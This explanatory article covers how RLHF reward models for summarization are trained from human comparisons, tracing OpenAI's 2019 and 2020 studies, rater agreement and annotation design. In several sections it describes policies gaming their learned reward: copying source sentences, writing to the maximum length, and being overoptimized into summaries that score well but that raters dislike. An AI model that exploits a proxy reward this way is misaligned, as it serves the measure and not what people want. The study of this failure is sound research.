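# Reward models trained on human comparisons of summaries: what they capture and how annotation design changes it

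## How comparisons of summaries become a reward

A reward model for summarization is a neural network that takes in a text and a summary of it and returns a single number, higher for summaries that people would prefer. Researchers build one by showing people two summaries of the same text, asking which is better, and fitting the network to the answers. They then use the number as the reward for training a second network, the language model that writes the summaries. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and summarization was one of the early language tasks researchers tried it on.

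The older way to train a summarizer was imitation. Developers collected texts with human-written summaries (the reference summaries), trained a model to reproduce them, and graded its output with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with the reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, argues that imitation falls short because its training objective does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym, and because it pushes the model to copy bad human summaries as well as good ones. Asking people which summary is better gets closer to what developers care about, but makes training depend on those people's answers.

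Developers still use this recipe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one component of "post-training", the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Another component covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Summaries have no single correct answer to check against, so developers use a learned reward, which Lambert calls "at best a proxy objective". How well that reward reflects what people want from a summary may depend on who answers, what they see and how researchers ask the question.

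### One post, two summaries

Stiennon and colleagues used posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often add a short summary of their post under the label TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). In one post from a wedding planning forum, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is due to look at wedding dresses on Friday with her future mother-in-law. She fears that she will break down over not having a mother and that her future mother-in-law will take offense. She is also struggling to put together a bridal party.

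Seven raters (people paid to judge summaries) compared two machine-written summaries of the same post. In summary A, the writer doubts whether to try on dresses and whether the bridal party can get anything done. Summary B is a single sentence in which she expects to become a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. A covers more of the post but contains an error, because the writer never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. B has no errors but leaves out most of the situation. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers hand-picked this pair for its difficulty, so it isn't typical, but it is a good example to follow through the pipeline because either choice is reasonable.

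### From answers to a reward

The reward model starts as a copy of a language model that can already write summaries. Developers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into one number, r(x, y), for post x and summary y.

To connect these numbers with people's choices, they assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind and which is closely related to chess ratings. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that A wins is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward gives

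P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over all comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the two summaries have equal rewards, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen summary's reward is higher by 1, and rises to 1.31 when it is lower by 1.

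Now let many raters judge one pair, with a share p choosing A. For a reward difference d the average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Its slope in d is σ(d) − p, so the loss bottoms out where σ(d) = p, which is to say at d = ln(p / (1 − p)). That formula converts any split of raters into a reward difference:

| Choose A | Choose B | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
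| 57% (4 of 7) | 43% (3 of 7) | 0.29 |
| 72% | 28% | ln(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.94 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 1% | 4.60 |
| 100% | 0% | no finite value |

When the vote is unanimous, widening the reward gap always lowers the loss a little further (0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.007 at a gap of 5), so the votes alone don't limit the gap. The same applies to most of the comparisons Stiennon and colleagues collected, because they usually got one answer per comparison, and a single answer is always unanimous. The rest of the training setup keeps the rewards finite. The same weights score every pair, so training on a similar pair where another rater chose the other way narrows the gap, and developers commonly stop after one pass through the data. The reward gap on the wedding pair would therefore mostly reflect how raters chose on other pairs with similar features, with little influence from the seven people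 who judged this one.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between raters who are inconsistent and raters who disagree with each other. It gives the same reward difference, 0.94, whether every rater would pick A 72 times out of 100, or 72 raters out of 100 firmly prefer A and the other 28 firmly prefer B.

The comparisons also don't determine how scores for different posts relate to each other. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted choice, because only differences enter the formula. Raters compare only summaries of the same post, so the constant can differ from post to post without changing those predictions. If a summary of the wedding post scores 2 and a summary of a post about dog fleas scores 1, the comparisons don't establish that the wedding summary is better. Stiennon and colleagues shift all scores by one constant so that the reference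 summaries average 0, but this doesn't determine the constant for each post.

The same researchers report that the human-written summaries they filtered out of their dataset scored more than 0.5 lower on average than those they kept, which they interpret as being about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred (exp(0.5) is about 1.65). Strictly, a gap of 0.5 means odds of 1.65 to 1, or a 62–38 split. Each post has one reference summary, so the removed and retained summaries presumably belong to different posts, and the interpretation holds only if the arbitrary offsets in the network's scores for each post average out. The offsets do no harm when training the summarizer, because each summary then competes only with other summaries of the same post.

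### From a reward to a policy

The policy is the language model that writes the summaries. In the OpenAI study, it was first trained to imitate the reference summaries. Reinforcement learning then repeated three steps without human judgment. The policy wrote a summary, the reward model scored the finished text, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more probable.

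Pure pursuit of the score would carry the policy towards text unlike anything raters had ever compared, so Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a charge for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes summary y for post x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so this term is called the KL penalty. In their account, it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

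The main runs used β = 0.05, which makes the penalty light. If the policy comes to write a summary 100 times as often as the starting model did, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23. The shift increases the total reward if the reward model's score rises by more than 0.23, the equivalent of raters splitting 56–44. The larger of the two final policies ended up 14 nats away from its starting point (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), for an average penalty of 0.7. Fourteen nats is a factor of about 1.2 million in probability, or about 1.4 per token in a summary of forty tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model writes.

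Maximizing R exaggerates the raters' preferences. The policy that maximizes it exactly would write each summary with probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.05, this raises the raters' odds to the twentieth power. If the reward model had learned the 4–3 split on the wedding pair perfectly, the ideal policy would favor A over B by a factor of (4/3)²⁰, about 315, on top of any preference the starting model had. A 72–28 split becomes a factor of about 160 million. Real training stops well short of that limit, but it still pushes a bare majority among raters toward near-certainty in the output.

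### How much raters agree

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same summary. Seven people rated the wedding pair: four chose A and three chose B. Of the 21 possible pairs of raters, 9 agree (6 among those who chose A and 3 among those who chose B), which is 43%. The rate across the whole training set of Stiennon and colleagues was 72%.

Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so the raw rate flatters. Kappa corrects for that:

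kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If raters agree on 72% of two-way choices and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement can be higher than 50%. If two raters each pick the longer summary 70% of the time and their choices are otherwise independent, they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of comparisons. With that baseline, 72% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33.

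If a population of raters splits 72–28 on a comparison, two raters drawn at random agree only 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²), so a 72–28 split is different from a 72% agreement rate. If every comparison were equally contested, 72% agreement would require a split of about 83–17, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.6. Real datasets mix easy pairs with very hard ones, so no single split describes them.

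High agreement doesn't make the answers right, either. Raters who all picked the longer summary without reading would agree perfectly.

### What "faithful" could mean

A reward can diverge from what people want at several points, because four things can differ from one another: what a person wants from a summary, the answer that person gives, the reward researchers fit to those answers, and the policy's behavior.

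A reader of the wedding post might want to know whether she has any advice to offer. She might still choose summary A because it mentions more, without noticing its error, and her choice would then not reflect what she wanted. A reward model fitted to thousands of such choices can exaggerate this preference for summaries that mention more. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against the reward model can then find summaries that score well but that no rater would pick. The same researchers saw this when they optimized policies heavily against an earlier reward model, and raters preferred the resulting summaries less often than the model predicted.

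A 2019 OpenAI experiment has been cited as an example of the gap between what people want and the answers they give. Its researchers reported that the raters had applied a different notion of quality from the one the researchers had in mind. But that mismatch was between what the researchers wanted and how the raters answered, so whether it counts as a failure depends on whose wants the reward is supposed to capture.

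Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that papers on RLHF rarely state what the raters are there to do, and that their designs fit three different roles: extension, evidence and authority. Each role has its own test of faithfulness.

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers on cases that the designers have no time to judge. Raters should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. Coyne places both the 2019 experiment and the 2020 study in this category, the 2020 study because it aimed for summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". The natural test is to have the designers judge a set of comparisons themselves and check whether the reward ranks the summaries the same way. Agreement among raters is a useful secondary check, and disagreement counts as noise. The 4–3 vote on the wedding pair is therefore only a clue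 to what the researchers would have said. In their written instructions, they listed "essence" above "accuracy" and gave more weight to qualities higher on the list, which suggests they would prefer A, but they also warned that there are no hard rules for trading one quality against another.

If raters supply evidence, the reward's target is something the designers don't decide, and the way to test the reward depends on what that target is. Whether the wedding post expresses doubt about trying on dresses is a question of fact, so the reward is tested against the text, with raters chosen for their competence. Agreement is again a good sign, because careful readers should reach the same answer. A reward meant to track accuracy is wrong if it puts A above B, however the raters voted.

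Whether most readers of such posts would prefer A is also a question of fact, but about a population. Here the raters should be a fair sample of that population, or people who know it well, and the result is the proportion who prefer A. Coyne advises against reducing this split to a yes or no, and against validating such data by agreement rates or the designers' own labels, since low agreement may accurately reflect differences between people. If the population divides 57–43, a reward difference of 0.29 would be accurate and a difference of 3 would be far too large. Seven raters are too few to establish that split, because the standard error on their 57% is about 19 percentage points.

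Raters could instead have authority, meaning that their choice binds because of who they are, as a legislature's vote binds even people who think it mistaken. Coyne doesn't think a lone paid rater has this authority. A group might have it if the designers draw it at random or as a representative sample of the public and agree to be bound by the result. Testing the reward would then mean checking who got a vote, whether anyone removed the dissenters, and whether the trained model follows the outcome. A reward could match the researchers' judgment on every pair and still fail this test. A would win the wedding pair under majority rule, but Coyne treats majority rule only as a starting point that needs its own moral defense.

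Some of these roles conflict. Designers who screen raters for agreement with themselves can't then present those raters as the voice of the public, and in Coyne's terms, mixing authority and extension is inconsistent. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, except when designers want whatever readers want and so should choose raters who are good at judging what that is. Stiennon and colleagues arguably fit this exception, because they judged a summary by how well it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary, yet selected and trained raters for agreement with the researchers. If the researchers are good judges of what readers need, raters who agree with them will be too, but a high agreement rate can't show that the researchers are good judges.

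Coyne proposes splitting the judgment into separate qualities and assigning each the role that suits it, such as evidence for factual accuracy and extension for style. The argument is conceptual. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why raters in this field agree so little, but does not measure this and asks for experiments on how instructions change answers. Stiennon and colleagues had thought summarization a mild case. They called the question of what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward" and reserved their doubts about researcher-made labels for tasks on which people disagree. How mild it is depends on how often raters split as they did over the wedding post, and on whether they split because they misread the text or wanted different things from it.

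## The 2019 OpenAI experiment that learned to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, applied the same basic method as the 2020 study to Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset (CNN/DM). The CNN/DM reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights published with each article. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones by a very large margin, but the researchers did not share this preference and found that the model was mostly copying sentences from the source.

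The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers gave it up to 500 tokens of a post or article followed by "TL;DR:", and it wrote up to 75 more tokens. GPT-2 can produce something like a summary this way with no extra training, which is called "zero-shot" use. In the main runs, the researchers started training from this zero-shot model and never trained it to imitate reference summaries.

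Raters working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, saw four summaries of the same text and picked the best one. Offering four spreads the effort of reading the source over more candidates. (An earlier version asked for scores from 1 to 10, which raters found hard to give consistently.) The Bradley–Terry formula extends directly to four options, with the probability of choosing summary i being

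P(i) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)).

The short instructions told raters that a good summary is useful, accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the text. For news, the researchers added that a summary is bad if it contains quotations that don't appear verbatim in the article. They didn't tell raters to mark down copying.

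The largest runs used 60,000 of these four-way choices. The researchers collected them "online", meaning while the policy trained, so raters kept seeing summaries from its latest version. They retrained the reward model 19 times along the way.

### What the raters preferred

To compare two models, the researchers had each summarize the same 1,024 texts, and three raters chose the better summary of each text by majority vote. The table gives the percentage of texts on which the model trained on 60,000 choices won, followed by its opponent's percentage.

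| Opponent | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot GPT-2 | 96–4 | 91–9 |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate references | 97–3 | 80–20 |
| Imitation first, then 60,000 choices | 80–20 | 74–26 |
| Reference summaries | 96–4 | 84–16 |
| Lead-3 | 45–55 | 40–60 |

Majority voting widens these margins. If every comparison were equally contested and raters voted independently, a 96% win rate would require only 88% of individual raters to prefer the model. The win over the reference summaries is still very large, and Ziegler and colleagues called it worrisome.

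The last row is odd because Lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source, beat a model trained on 60,000 human choices. Lead-3 also beat the reference summaries, by 97–3 on TL;DR and 89–11 on CNN/DM. On both datasets, the model that combined imitation with human choices scored higher on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, than the model that raters preferred to it.

### How copying took over

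OpenAI's companion post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the share of summary sentences that don't appear in the source. The copied share below is 100% minus that figure. The researchers produced the accuracy counts by reading summaries of 30 texts per dataset and checking whether the source supported every statement.

| Summaries from | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/DM | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/DM |
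|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot GPT-2 | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| 60,000 choices | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then 60,000 choices | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human writers (references) | 1.1% | 3.3% | no count | no count |

Thirty texts is a small sample, but the gap between 26 and 8 on TL;DR is far too large to be due to chance. The paraphrasing models often swapped names or merged sentences into claims the source didn't make.

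These numbers suggest that the policy learned to copy because raters were looking for accuracy. At the start, its summaries were mostly false, but it sometimes copied a sentence, and a copied sentence is nearly always true. A rater choosing the most accurate of four summaries would therefore often pick one with copied text. Copied sentences are also quicker to check than paraphrases, because a rater only has to find them in the source rather than understand the source and compare meanings.

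The reward model is trained on which summary each rater chose, not on the rater's reasons. A careful rater who chooses a copied summary because it is true produces the same data as a hurried rater who chooses it because it is copied. As long as nearly all the true summaries are copied, the comparisons can't distinguish the two reasons, and copying is probably easier for a network to detect than truth.

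Reinforcement learning then amplified whatever the reward model had learned, and the KL penalty did little to limit behavior the starting model already showed. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled rewards to a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's summaries and set the penalty's β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Raising the share of copied sentences on news twelvefold, from 8% to 98%, incurs a penalty of roughly 0.1 × ln 12, or 0.25 of a standard deviation of reward, per sentence.

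Online data collection could then have made the copying persist. Once the policy mostly copies, raters mostly choose between sets of copied sentences, and their choices reveal little about whether a good paraphrase would have been better.

The policy varied what it copied. It opened with the first three words of the source on 28.3% of Reddit posts and 77.6% of news articles. When the source began with a throwaway opening, such as "hello" or a headline-style label with a colon, those rates were 0.2% and 1.4%. The researchers called the policy a "smart copier" but didn't attribute this selectivity to the reward model, because zero-shot GPT-2 skipped these openings too.

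### Why quality control missed it

Ziegler and colleagues warned that evaluating a model with the same pool of raters who trained it is "perilous". Testing on new articles guards against a model that has memorized its training texts, but the same raters may still take the same shortcuts when they judge the new summaries. If they favor copied text, the policy learns to copy and then scores well for copying, so a 96–4 win could come from an excellent summarizer or from one that exploits the shortcut. Comparisons with lead-3 and the reference summaries exposed the problem because the researchers could judge the quality of both independently. They knew what lead-3 does and could read the reference summaries themselves.

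The researchers labeled results themselves to check models during the project. They were uneasy about publishing such numbers, and published only the accuracy counts above from this labeling.

Agreement rates gave some warning. Two of the researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of TL;DR choices, where picking one of the four summaries at random would produce 25% agreement. The main text reports 46% agreement between researchers and raters, but a table in the appendix gives 38% for that pairing (standard error 5 points) and 46% for raters with one another. The main text probably uses the wrong row, because its figure for a separate writing task also matches the table's row for raters with one another. Corrected for chance, agreement rates of 60%, 46% and 38% correspond to kappas of 0.47, 0.28 and 0.17.

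If the table is right, raters agreed with each other somewhat more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut. But the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. The researchers also measured agreement only on summaries from the starting model, which rarely copied, so these rates provide little evidence about how raters judged copying, which turned out to matter.

Scale's screening of raters had a similar weakness. Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed people who did badly on them. But the test questions also used summaries from the starting model. As the policy changed, the real questions began to look different from the test questions, so a rater could in principle answer the test questions carefully and rush the rest. A rater who always chose copied text would also often have passed, because copying and accuracy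 usually went together in those early summaries.

Part of the difficulty was the question itself, which often made raters weigh an omission against an error, as in the wedding pair. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters instead to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still accept that the other has found a real one.

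### Did raters simply want copied sentences?

OpenAI attributed the copying to raters who wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The researchers inferred this rule from the results, particularly the raters' preference for copied text over reference summaries that the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. But raters who read carefully and preferred the copied sentences would have produced the same results. In that case, the reward model learned what the raters wanted, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

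For news, the evidence supports the raters more than OpenAI's account does. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely and paid them by the hour, which removed the incentive to rush. These raters still scored lead-3 above the CNN/DM references, at 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Lead-3 summaries were 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after adjusting for length. The researchers then reviewed 143 comparisons, focusing on the 20 in which raters had preferred lead-3 by three points or more. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 view that the references were accurate.

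The dataset also favors lead-3. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) reports that the fourth sentence of many CNN/DM articles is "scroll down for video", and that the first three sentences of those articles are often a good enough summary.

Other readers have preferred human-written summaries to copied openings. In *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants ranked summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and put the human-written one first 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the opening sentences. So even on these articles, a preference for copied openings depends on who is judging and how researchers set up the task.

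Raters seem more likely to have used the shortcut on Reddit posts. Lead-3 beat the TL;DR references 97–3 in 2019, yet Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying baselines did poorly on TL;DR with their better-trained raters. They had also removed very short references, which accounts for some of the reversal. One 2019 reference, written for a long post about a musician, was "Emma music gud yes very love magic", which careful raters would reject too. Still, when a post about someone's problem opens with three sentences of background, those sentences usually don't state the problem, so it's hard to see why careful readers would choose the opening 97% of the time.

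A milder preference for copying seems to be genuine. Stiennon and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the summary sharing more text with the post, using pairs of TL;DR summaries from one imitation-trained model. The rule matched the researchers' own choices 62% of the time and the raters' 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers favoured copied text at least as much as the raters they had trained, presumably because copied text tends to be true.

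Both readings are probably partly right. Raters had good reason to prefer copied text in this experiment, where paraphrases were usually wrong, and some of them probably also stopped checking anything else. Separating the two explanations would have required comparing copied sentences with accurate paraphrases, which GPT-2 rarely wrote. Either way, the reward failed in Coyne's "extension" role, in which raters stand in for the designers, though it was at least partly sound as evidence of what readers like in news summaries.

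### Online and offline collection

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model "offline", using 60,000 human choices that were all among summaries from the starting GPT-2. A reward model trained this way has no examples of the kind of text the policy later learns to write, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's writing diverges from GPT-2's. Raters preferred the online model by 64% to 36% on TL;DR and 65% to 35% on CNN/DM. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR, without explaining the difference.) The offline summaries were also often inaccurate. For two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, online collection made no real difference.

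It is unclear how reliable the summarization result is. With 1,024 texts, the sampling error on 64% is only about 1.5 points, but that ignores variation between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues warned that this variation is considerable and that repeating runs with human raters is expensive. They were discussing the online model's three-point lead in ROUGE on news, which they said might be largely noise. The human evaluations show the same instability. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 choices lost 40–60 to one trained on 30,000, and more data shouldn't make a summarizer worse. If chance differences between runs can produce a 60–40 result in the wrong direction, a 64–36 result in the expected direction is only weak evidence, though the similar margin on both datasets strengthens it a little.

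Later work makes the advantage of fresh summaries more credible. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model to them. On TL;DR posts, a policy that wrote new summaries in each of five rounds clearly beat one trained for five passes over the first round's summaries. Outside summarization, *CroCo* (2026) found that replacing a model's own outputs with another model's in the comparisons cut the gains to at most 1.7 points. However, an existing reward model picked the winners in the TL;DR experiment, so it isolates the benefit of fresh summaries but leaves out the 2019 problem of people having to judge them quickly.

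Scale had to return answers within about 30 minutes so that training could continue. It often identified a poor rater only after the reward model had trained on some of that person's answers, and the researchers sometimes noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. They thought data quality was the main limit on their results and that online collection lowered it. The offline run doesn't test this, because they had collected its data under the same time pressure.

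As a compromise, they proposed working in batches. They would collect a large set of choices at a slower pace, train the reward model, hold it fixed while the policy trains, then collect choices on the new policy's summaries and repeat. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes a similar compromise to reduce costs, generating a batch of the current model's outputs before training instead of using a judge throughout. OpenAI's 2020 study also switched to batches and changed how the researchers worked with raters.

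## The 2020 OpenAI study that redesigned the labeling

After the 2019 model learned to copy, Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into the raters. Collecting the training data took thousands of hours of paid rating and a good deal of the researchers' own time. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and raters preferred summaries from models trained on these comparisons to the ones the original posters had written. The researchers described their data collection in detail, so readers can trace the effects of many of their decisions on the reward.

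### Choosing the posts and capping the length

The TL;DR dataset contains about 3 million posts. The researchers removed duplicates, kept only posts from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. They then kept only posts whose reference summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, which left 123,169 posts.

About two thirds of these posts are about relationships, so the reward model learned what a good summary is largely from posts asking strangers for advice. A probable side effect appeared in a test on r/tifu, a subreddit where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't looking for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries there, the smaller reward model (1.3 billion parameters) scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. The larger one (6.7 billion) did so about a quarter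 of the time.

The researchers restricted the length of the references to reduce the effect of length on quality. In practice, the upper limit mostly determined the length of the model's summaries. According to OpenAI's post about the study, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing summaries of the longest length allowed.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the procedure with openly available models. They suspect that OpenAI enforced the cap by giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary that hadn't ended within 48 tokens, regardless of its content. If so, part of the objective came from neither the raters nor the reward model. They also found that the summaries raters compared weren't restricted to the same range. By their count, some ran to 169 tokens, while the longest reference had 53. The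 median lengths of chosen and rejected summaries were close, though, at 32 and 30 tokens.

### Teaching raters the researchers' standard

The researchers used their own judgment as the standard, so they first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early raters, and drafted instructions from those discussions. They then hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

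New raters were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers. After that, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers track agreement, show raters where they had disagreed and dismiss the weakest. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a chat room and discussed disagreements with them over video calls.

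The researchers' judgment also influenced which reward models they chose. They trained each model several times from different random starting points and kept the version that best predicted raters' choices on held-out comparisons. They tested only on choices that raters had made confidently enough that the researchers expected to agree with about 80% of them.

Raters' standards could also have drifted over such a long project. As a check, most batches included comparisons between reference summaries and summaries from a supervised model (one trained only by imitation). The share of raters preferring one to the other stayed roughly constant.

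Twenty-one raters, about a quarter of the contractors, answered a voluntary, anonymous demographic survey. Of these, 62% were women, 43% were White and 24% Southeast Asian. The largest national groups were American (45%) and Filipino (30%). Most were under 40, none was 60 or older, and about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree. The contractors who didn't respond could be quite different. In Coyne's "extension" role, raters stand in for the designers, so their backgrounds matter only if they affect how well the raters learn the designers' standard. The raters would be a poor sample for learning what Reddit readers want, because the researchers selected people who agreed with them.

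### What raters had to do

Before seeing a post, raters read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. The researchers called these notes "naive interpretations" and found that they revealed ambiguities a rater might miss after reading the post. For example, someone who reads only Summary B of the wedding post, in which the writer expects to become a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, can't tell that the post is about shopping for a wedding dress. The step should favor summaries that make sense on their own, which was the researchers' stated aim, but they didn't report collecting the same judgments without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

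The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance:

1. Essence: whether the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: whether it is easy to read.
3. Accuracy: whether it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: whether it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. Concision: whether it is short and to the point.
6. Style: whether it is written in the style of the post.

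Concision is near the bottom, which fits raters' preference for longer summaries. The purpose criterion may also have contributed to the reward model's high scores for "What should I do?", since most of the posts ask for advice.

Raters answered on a 9-point scale running from confidence that one summary was better to confidence that the other was. The training loss used only the side they chose, so a hesitant answer counted as much as a certain one. Huang and colleagues measured how often their largest reward model predicted the rater's choice at each point on the scale:

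| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

They took a rating of 1 to mean very low confidence and were surprised that the model was so accurate at that rating. But the scale is two-sided, so 1 and 9 should both mean high confidence. Accuracy should therefore be lowest in the middle, and it is. The discarded ratings thus contained information about which choices were close.

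Stiennon and colleagues tried removing doubtful answers, but filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence answers were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing raters with poorer agreement didn't help either. One explanation is that hesitant choices are right slightly more often than not, and their errors mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Filtering also shrinks the training set. In the study, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so a filter that discards half of them has to gain roughly that much to break even. Later researchers have studied this question again using the comparisons that several people judged.

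### An unplanned mixture of summaries

The researchers had no systematic plan for which summaries to compare. They trained a reward model, used it to produce better summaries, sent some of those to raters and then retrained on everything collected so far. Some of the new summaries came from reinforcement learning and others from best-of-N, which means sampling N summaries and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Their breakdown by source accounts for 64,709 comparisons, nearly the whole dataset. Adding up its rows gives these totals:

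| Summaries compared | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and machine-written | 28,242 | 44% |
| Two from the same model or sampling method | 26,831 | 41% |
| Two from different models or sampling methods | 9,636 | 15% |

A reward model probably learns different things from comparing a reference with a machine-written summary than from comparing two summaries by the same model. A reference and a machine-written summary can differ in style, length and quality at once, so the reward model might predict many of the choices by detecting which text a machine wrote. Two summaries from the same model share most of their style, so a rater is more likely to choose between them based on content.

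Comparisons between outputs of the same model and comparisons between outputs of different models may not fit on a single reward scale. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. When the answers came from two versions of the same model, the log-odds of the vote were 1.37 times as large as the models' Bradley–Terry scores predicted. A predicted 60–40 split would become about 64–36. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the same could happen in reward-model training, where developers mix pairs from one model with pairs from different models. They offer this as a hypothesis because Arena scores each chatbot as a whole, whereas a reward model scores each answer.

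The mixture also leans towards early, weaker summaries. About 54% of the comparisons involve only reference summaries and outputs of the first two supervised models, and 23% include a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. None includes a summary from the final policies, which the researchers trained afterwards.

A single accuracy figure for the reward model is hard to interpret because the data mixes many kinds of comparison. Huang and colleagues counted 47 pairings of summary sources in the released training data and 241 in the validation data. Their largest reward model predicted 69% of validation choices overall, but its accuracy ranged from 63% to 77% depending on the batch. Their smallest model did no better than chance on one batch.

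### How good the summaries were

Raters preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size and about 70% for the 6.7B policy trained on comparisons.

Some of that advantage came from the policy's longer summaries. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted raters' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate what raters would choose if the lengths were equal. The 6.7B policy's win rate fell to about 65%, a drop in log-odds from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for about 27% of its advantage over the references. Whether to correct for length depends on what the summary is for, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

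The researchers also asked raters to score summaries from 1 to 7. The larger policy's summaries got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the supervised model of the same size. They also scored higher on accuracy, coherence and, most of all, coverage. That fits the instructions' emphasis on essence, although the extra length probably also raised the coverage scores.

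Huang and colleagues found the same broad pattern using GPT-3.5 instead of human raters. Their largest policy's summaries beat the references in nearly 80% of comparisons. The policy beat the supervised model at every summary length, but its win rate again rose with length.

This time, the policies didn't learn to rely mainly on copying. The researchers measured what share of a summary's word pairs appeared in the same order in the post. This overlap was 46.0% for the larger policy and 48.9% for its supervised counterpart. For the smaller policy, it rose slightly, from 49.0% to 53.3%. The two studies together don't establish how much the new labeling procedure contributed, because the researchers had also moved to larger models, collected data in batches and started from a model trained on reference summaries. In 2019, starting from such a model was enough to keep copying low, even with the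 old procedure.

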